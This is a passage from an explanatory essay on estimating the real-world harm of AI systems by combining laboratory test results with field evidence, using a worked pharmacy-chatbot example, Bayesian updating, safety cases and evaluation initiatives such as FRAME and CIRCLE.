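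The laboratory scores may still have had some value. In a comparison of ten versions, for example, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, even before any correction, so a moderately useful score would often fall short. GitHub also presumably didn't run live tests on versions that had done badly in the laboratory, and the versions it did test may have been too similar to tell apart. Similarly, height hardly predicts who scores most in a professional basketball league, because nearly all the players are tall.

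OpenAI mostly forecast how often a behaviour would occur, while GitHub wanted to know which of several similar versions users would prefer. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) argues that a company deciding whether to release an update needs to know whether changes in the test score predict changes in the live outcome across a set of comparable updates. A test can meet that requirement even if its estimate of the absolute error rate is far off.

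Both companies studied their own products. To measure how large the gap usually is, a study would have to choose products at random from many developers, record a forecast for each before release, and publish every outcome. It would be expensive but wouldn't have to be huge. If 15 of 50 products turned out much worse than forecast, the share among all such products would probably be between 19% and 44%. That range is wide, but no such estimate currently exists.

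## Combining both kinds of evidence in one judgement

An evaluator can't correct a test score by a standard factor without knowing how much laboratory results usually differ from results in use. The evaluator can instead estimate the risk of one system in one setting, taking each number from whichever source measures it best.

### Expected harm, factor by factor

Suppose a chain of pharmacies wants a chatbot that tells customers whether they can take two medicines together. Its worst failure is to approve a dangerous combination. Some customers name both medicines. Others ask vaguely about "my blood pressure tablet", and the chatbot has to find out which tablet they mean or guess. The calculation is the one for the health assistant's harmful events, with severity added. For each situation, the expected harm is:

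uses × share of uses in that situation × failure rate in that situation × chance that a failure causes harm × severity

The total is the sum over all situations. Suppose customers ask about 1,000 dangerous combinations a month, and half of those questions are vague. Suppose also that one failure in ten puts somebody in hospital, for four days on average.

| Per month | Clear questions | Vague questions | Total |
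|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about dangerous combinations | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Failure rate | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Dangerous combinations approved | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Customers harmed | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Days in hospital | 4 | 20 | 24 |

The evaluator has to multiply separately for each situation and then add the results, because the chance that a failure causes harm may differ between situations. For example, confused or very ill customers may be more likely both to ask vaguely and to come to harm. If a failure harmed 5% of the customers who asked clearly and 15% of those who asked vaguely, the chatbot would harm eight people a month instead of six, even though the average of the two percentages is still 10%.

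As with the health assistant, only the failure rate comes mainly from the laboratory.

| Factor | Laboratory source | Field source |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | None | Usage logs, or records of the service being replaced |
| Share of each situation | None | A sample of real questions |
| Failure rate in each situation | Test cases of each kind | A check on a smaller sample |
| Chance that a failure causes harm | Volunteers working through scenarios, as a rough guide | Follow-up of affected customers |
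| Severity | None | Hospital records and medical research |

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* uses a shorter version, the number of queries times the failure rate. This shows that two models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in expected incidents, but it counts a harmless incident and a fatal one equally.

### Reweighting the laboratory result

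The chatbot's developer tested it on 1,000 dangerous combinations, of which 900 were clear questions and 100 were vague. It failed on 18 of the clear ones and 10 of the vague ones. The overall failure rate depends on the mix:

laboratory mix: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

mix in use: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%

The pharmacy chain can learn the mix before the chatbot has any users by reading questions that customers have already typed to its pharmacists.

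Reweighting makes the result less precise, because the 100 vague cases now carry half the weight. If *w* is the weight of each case and the weights add up to 1, the effective number of cases is 1 / Σw². Here it is 360, so the 1,000 tests give about as much precision as 360 equally weighted ones. In a more extreme example, *PowerBench* (2026), a study of bias in language models, weighted 24 models by their share of real requests, and one model was so popular that the effective number was only 5.3. Repeating the analysis without that model raised the effective number to 12.4, and the results on nationality, AI agents and language still held. The pharmacy chain could likewise check whether its conclusion depends on a few vague test cases.

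The calculation assumes that the failure rates within each situation carry over from the laboratory. This would be false if real customers were vaguer than the people who wrote the test cases, for example by asking about "the little white one". A small field sample can test the assumption. Suppose the chain runs the chatbot on 200 stored customer questions about dangerous combinations, 100 clear and 100 vague, and pharmacists check the answers. If the laboratory rates carry over, there should be about two failures on the clear questions and ten on the vague ones. The pharmacists find three on the clear questions, which is close to the expected number, and 19 on the vague ones. If the true rate for vague questions were 10%, 19 or more failures would occur only about 0.5% of the time, so the assumption is probably false for vague questions.

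A sample this small can reveal only large differences. If the pharmacists had found 12 failures on the vague questions, the true failure rate could have been from about 6% to 20%.

Williams and colleagues separated the same two sources of error in their forecasts for GPT-5.4. They measured the effect of a change in what people asked by having the model answer conversations from its predecessor's users and from its own, then comparing the results. They measured the effect of the artificial test environment by comparing the model's replayed answers to its own users with its live answers. The two errors sometimes partly cancelled out, so an accurate overall forecast doesn't prove that both errors were small.

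### Updating the estimate with field data

The chain now has two estimates for vague questions, 10% from the laboratory and 19% from the field sample. Discarding the laboratory result would waste 100 test cases, but giving it equal weight would treat invented questions as if they were real ones. A Bayesian calculation allows something in between. The evaluator starts from the laboratory result, counts each laboratory case as a fraction *w* of a field case, and adds the field data:

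updated rate = (w × laboratory failures + field failures) / (w × laboratory cases + field cases)

If a laboratory case counts for a fifth of a field case, the combined estimate is (2 + 19) / (20 + 100), or 17.5%. This is the same as updating a Beta(2, 18) distribution to a Beta(21, 99). The true rate probably lies between 11% and 25%.

| Weight of a laboratory case | Updated failure rate on vague questions |
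|---|---|
| 0 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 17.5% |
| 1 | 14.5% |

For clear questions, the same calculation with a weight of 0.2 gives a failure rate of 2.4%. With half of the questions vague, the overall rate is about 10%, and the expected harm rises from 24 to about 40 days in hospital a month.

The weight is a judgement, so the evaluator should choose it before looking at the field data. The best guide is how well earlier laboratory rates predicted field rates for similar products. Even the forecasts that Williams and colleagues based on real conversations had sizeable errors, so a low weight seems right for invented test cases. The choice matters less as field data accumulate. With 190 failures in 1,000 vague field questions, the updated rate would be between 18% and 19% whatever the weight.

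### How much a clean test should change a decision

Often the evaluator has to decide between "safe enough" and "not safe enough" after a test without failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far such a result should shift the odds. Suppose a model produces harmful answers either 1% of the time, which would be too often, or 0.5% of the time, which would be acceptable. The evaluator thinks both equally likely and then runs 520 prompts without a harmful answer. The odds that the model has the higher rate change by a factor of:

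(0.99 / 0.995)^520 ≈ 0.07

The probability of the higher rate therefore falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean test would multiply the odds by 0.77, and the probability would fall only to 44%.

Kaur derives the amount of evidence needed from how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, the developer should release a model only when the odds that it is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. Starting from even odds, that takes 915 clean prompts if the unsafe rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

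Skilled red teaming can shift the odds much faster. If a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it would break 85% of safe models instead of 10%, its failure lowers those odds by a factor of only 1.5. Interpreting the result therefore requires the attack success rate against safe models as well as unsafe ones.

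These calculations apply to the test prompts. Kaur compared two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Real attacks might resemble the benchmarks more closely, but no large public collection of them exists for comparison. Without some reason to connect benchmark prompts to real ones, a clean benchmark result does not establish an upper limit on the rate of harm in use.

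### When most of the factors are guesses

The pharmacy chain can measure or look up every factor, but for deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks, evaluators have to estimate most of them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected harm from each type of attack as the number of attempts a year, times the chance of success, times the harm per success. It then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. A further factor accounts for how the developer releases the model. This factor is 1 for a public interface and lower for vetted customers, but it can exceed 1 for a model that anyone can download, because people can remove its safeguards.

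Laboratory tests mainly help estimate an attack's chance of success. An attack usually takes several steps, all of which have to work. An attacker with an 80% chance at each of five steps succeeds 33% of the time, and one with a 90% chance succeeds 59% of the time, so modest help at every step can nearly double the success rate. Anterola and colleagues get evidence about such chains from tests in which AI agents attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

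Anterola and colleagues estimate that cybercrime already causes about $500 billion in harm a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. With a baseline this uncertain, measuring an agent's success rate to the nearest percentage point would hardly improve the final estimate. Anterola and colleagues describe their other values as illustrative assumptions, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold.

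Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, fill such gaps with expert estimates. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range for every factor. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and multiplies them to produce a range for the total harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how cybersecurity experts can link this calculation to a benchmark by looking at tasks a model can solve, then estimating how likely attackers with that model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a network of such probabilities to turn benchmark scores into expected annual losses.

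The results are still opinions, but events can contradict them. Murray and colleagues give the example of a forecast that damage will rise tenfold. If damage then stays level, a reviewer knows that something in the model was wrong, whereas a forecast of a "significant" increase is hard to refute. Data on harm attributable to AI are still scarce, so most of these forecasts remain unchecked.

### Averages, maximums and separate scores

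An evaluator with several results also has to decide how to report them, which Keller and colleagues at NIST's testing centre list as an open question. For example, an evaluator might have to report that the pharmacy chatbot failed on 2.8% of the laboratory cases and 11% of the real questions, and that red teamers got it to recommend a lethal dose in one of 50 attempts.

| Summary | What the chain would report | Main weakness |
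|---|---|---|
| Average of laboratory and field | 6.9% failures | Describes neither the test nor real use |
| Maximum of laboratory and field | 11% failures | Ignores all other results, and the highest may be the least precise |
| Separate reporting | All three results | Leaves readers to weigh them |
| Safety case | An argument that uses all three results | Takes longer, and its author may want a particular answer |

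Taking the average resembles the Bayesian calculation, but nobody has justified the weights. Taking the maximum, as NIST did in the ARIA pilot, is more cautious. It isn't obvious how either method should account for the lethal-dose answer, because the red teamers' success rate doesn't estimate how often customers will get such an answer.

Separate reporting therefore seems the best default. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) suggests publishing a score weighted by real use for a few standard settings and reporting rare, dangerous failures separately. One test it would keep separate is TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions and so don't measure typical accuracy. For risks too uncertain for precise numbers, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes broad bands, with six levels of severity from marginal to globally catastrophic and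 a separate scale for likelihood.

Readers can weigh separate results only if the reports are complete. In nine safety disclosures published by AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The pharmacy chain might argue that the chatbot will do no more harm than the pharmacists who now answer typed questions. If the pharmacists approve 3% of dangerous combinations, that argument fails, because the chatbot approves an estimated 10%.

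Writing the case may also show how to repair the system. If the chatbot passed every vague question to a pharmacist, the rate would be about 2.4% on clear questions and 3% on vague ones, or 2.7% overall. The new argument depends on five claims:

1. The chatbot recognises vague questions.
2. Its failure rate on clear questions is about 2.4%.
3. The pharmacists answer the vague questions as well as before.
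4. Customers are no more likely to act on a chatbot's mistake than on a pharmacist's.
5. The chain would notice if any of this changed.

Laboratory tests and the stored questions can support the first two claims, but the other three need evidence from the pharmacies. The margin between 2.7% and 3% is small, so the chain would want a larger sample of clear questions before relying on it.

Murray and colleagues point out that high confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in each of the others. Small doubts add up, as they do with the four premises behind a laboratory result. If the doubts are unrelated, 95% confidence in each of the five claims gives only 77% confidence in all five. If the doubts are related, for example because the same pharmacist judged all the evidence, the figure could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. Murray and colleagues regard risk models and safety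 cases as complementary, since a risk model sets out the causes of harm step by step and can provide evidence for the safety case's argument.

An AI system can change after its developer has finished the safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends a "living" safety case, in which every piece of evidence has a date and a version number, and performance indicators are linked to particular claims. If the share of vague questions that the chatbot passes on fell from 99% to 90% after an update, the chain would have reason to doubt its first claim.

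### FRAME: a shared place to test

Few pharmacies could afford to gather all this evidence themselves. The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, plans to do it for many organisations at once. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, distinguish three layers of evidence:

- *Abstract knowledge* is about what a model can do in principle, and comes mostly from benchmarks.
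- *Contextual knowledge* is about what happened in a particular setting, and comes from pilots, audits, red teaming and incident reports.
- *Systematic knowledge* is about effects across many organisations over time, and comes from long studies and monitoring at several sites.

A study of generative AI in a workplace illustrates the layers. Benchmarks alone might have led managers to expect higher productivity, but researchers observed that employees took on more tasks and worked more intensely. Only studies of many workplaces could establish how common this is.

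FRAME's testing sandbox is supposed to collect the third kind of evidence. Thousands of people would work through realistic tasks online with a commercial AI system and describe what they did, including when they gave up. Scripted chatbot sessions would run through the same tasks. Both people and a language model would then classify both sets of sessions, using the same criteria. Invented figures for the share of sessions that go smoothly show why this could be useful:

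| | Classified by people | Classified by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted sessions | 90% | 92% |
| Sessions with real participants | 65% | 80% |

Real use lowers the share by 25 percentage points according to the human classification, but by only 12 points according to the language model's. An evaluator who relied on the language model would therefore miss about half of the drop.

The second component, a metrics hub, would turn the sessions into six kinds of indicators: how much people use a system, how they work with it, how well it serves different groups, early signs of harm, value to the organisation, and long-term effects on society. FRAME would recreate the work with stand-in tasks and suitable participants, such as nurses, instead of using an organisation's internal data. This protects privacy, but the pharmacy chain would still have to supply its own figures for the number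 of questions and the mix of clear and vague ones.

FRAME has not yet shown that the approach works. Schwartz and Waters describe infrastructure that is still under development and leave the exact formulas for later. Neither their paper nor the forum's web page, Virginia State University's *FRAME*, reports trial results.

### CIRCLE: from a concern to a measurement

In *CIRCLE*, a paper for a 2026 conference, Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) propose a six-stage procedure for deciding what to measure. The procedure, which they developed as part of FRAME, starts with the concerns of people who will live with a system. They illustrate the stages with a chatbot for schools.

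| Stage | In the school example | Written output |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Teachers and others say they worry about over-reliance on the chatbot | Context brief |
| Identify | Evaluators define over-reliance and design tasks that could reveal it | Evaluation design plan |
| Represent | Teachers from different schools try the chatbot, alongside automated tests | Evaluation execution plan |
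| Compare | Evaluators count how often teachers review quizzes that the chatbot wrote | Findings synthesis report |
| Learn | Teachers and evaluators discuss what the findings mean for their schools | Stakeholder insights brief |
| Extend | Schools keep track of use and learning | Continuous monitoring plan |

The procedure links each number to the concern that prompted it, so a school can object if the number seems to measure something else. In the quiz example, a teacher who reviews fewer quizzes may have become careless, or may have learned that the chatbot's quizzes are reliable. Evaluators would also need to measure the quality of the quizzes to tell which.

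CIRCLE also includes people who don't use AI, since a chatbot may affect them too. Evaluators can recruit extra non-users and give their answers more weight, a form of the reweighting that the pharmacy chain used.

The school example is hypothetical, and the paper reports no data. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is slower and more expensive than automated tests. They argue that it improves several kinds of validity, which is plausible but untested. A fair test would evaluate the same products with CIRCLE and with ordinary benchmarks, then check which results better predicted the problems users later had.

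### Objections to relying on field evidence

A developer can't wait for several engineered pandemics to find out how often a model helps cause one. Their absence isn't very reassuring either, because by the rule of three, three years without a disaster are compatible with a rate of one a year.

This objection is right about the frequency of catastrophes, but it also applies to benchmarks. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 clean trials can't halve the odds that a model is unsafe if the harm rate in question is below about 1 in 70,000. Better sampling helps somewhat. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for it. Suppose 1% of conversations are of a risky type, and one in 10,000 of these ends in a serious failure. A random sample of a million conversations would contain about one such failure, whereas a million of the risky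 type would contain about 100. The evaluator can multiply the measured rate by 1% to get the overall rate. But the method misses failures in conversations that nobody thought risky.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance of a harmful answer to each query, even when that chance is very small. It finds that rewording a query without changing its meaning can change this chance by several orders of magnitude. Laboratory estimates of rare harm therefore depend on wording, and field evidence can at least show how people word their requests. For catastrophic harms, it makes sense to treat near misses or signs of misuse in the field as reasons for concern, but not to treat their absence as a reason to dismiss a worrying laboratory result.

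Some field evidence can be collected before anyone is exposed to the system. The pharmacy chain learned its mix of questions from an existing service and tested the chatbot on stored questions. The number of uses and the severity of harm can also come from existing records. Estimating the chance that a customer acts on a wrong answer does require exposing people to the chatbot, because it depends on how they respond. Volunteers can provide a rough estimate, and a staged release limits how many people are at risk if the estimate is wrong.

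Studies can also take so long that the developer replaces the model before they finish. Replacing the model makes some factors obsolete much faster than others. A new version of the chatbot will have new failure rates, but customers will probably still ask vague questions about half the time. Suppose the new version fails on 1% of clear laboratory questions and 6% of vague ones. For the old version, the updated estimates were 1.2 times the laboratory rate for clear questions and 1.75 times the rate for vague ones. Applying the same ratios to the new version gives 1.2% and 10.5%, or about 6% overall. The chain can use this estimate until it has a new field sample.

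These ratios may not hold if the new version makes different kinds of mistake, or if customers start to trust it with harder questions. Williams and colleagues suggest keeping up with such changes by using the most recent conversations available. For trials with people, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes version-tracking systems and standard collections of tasks, which should make it quicker to repeat a study with a new model.

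The hardest objection to answer seems to be that developers hold most of the data. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling on all leading AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. Under its proposal, evaluators would keep editorial control, disclose their methods and the terms of their access, and accept no payment that depends on what they find. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make such access produce useful results.

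Outsiders can find some failures without access. Longpre and Appel (2025) say in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers don't report the flaws they discover, partly because they lack legal protection. They propose a standard report form and a centre that would pass each report to all affected companies. These reports would reveal more kinds of failure, but not how often they occur.

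An outside evaluator could calculate failure rates without the full logs if the developer published the number of uses, answers checked and failures found for each situation. These totals need not reveal anyone's conversation. The evaluator would still have to check a sample of the underlying conversations, perhaps with the privacy-preserving methods announced in NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).
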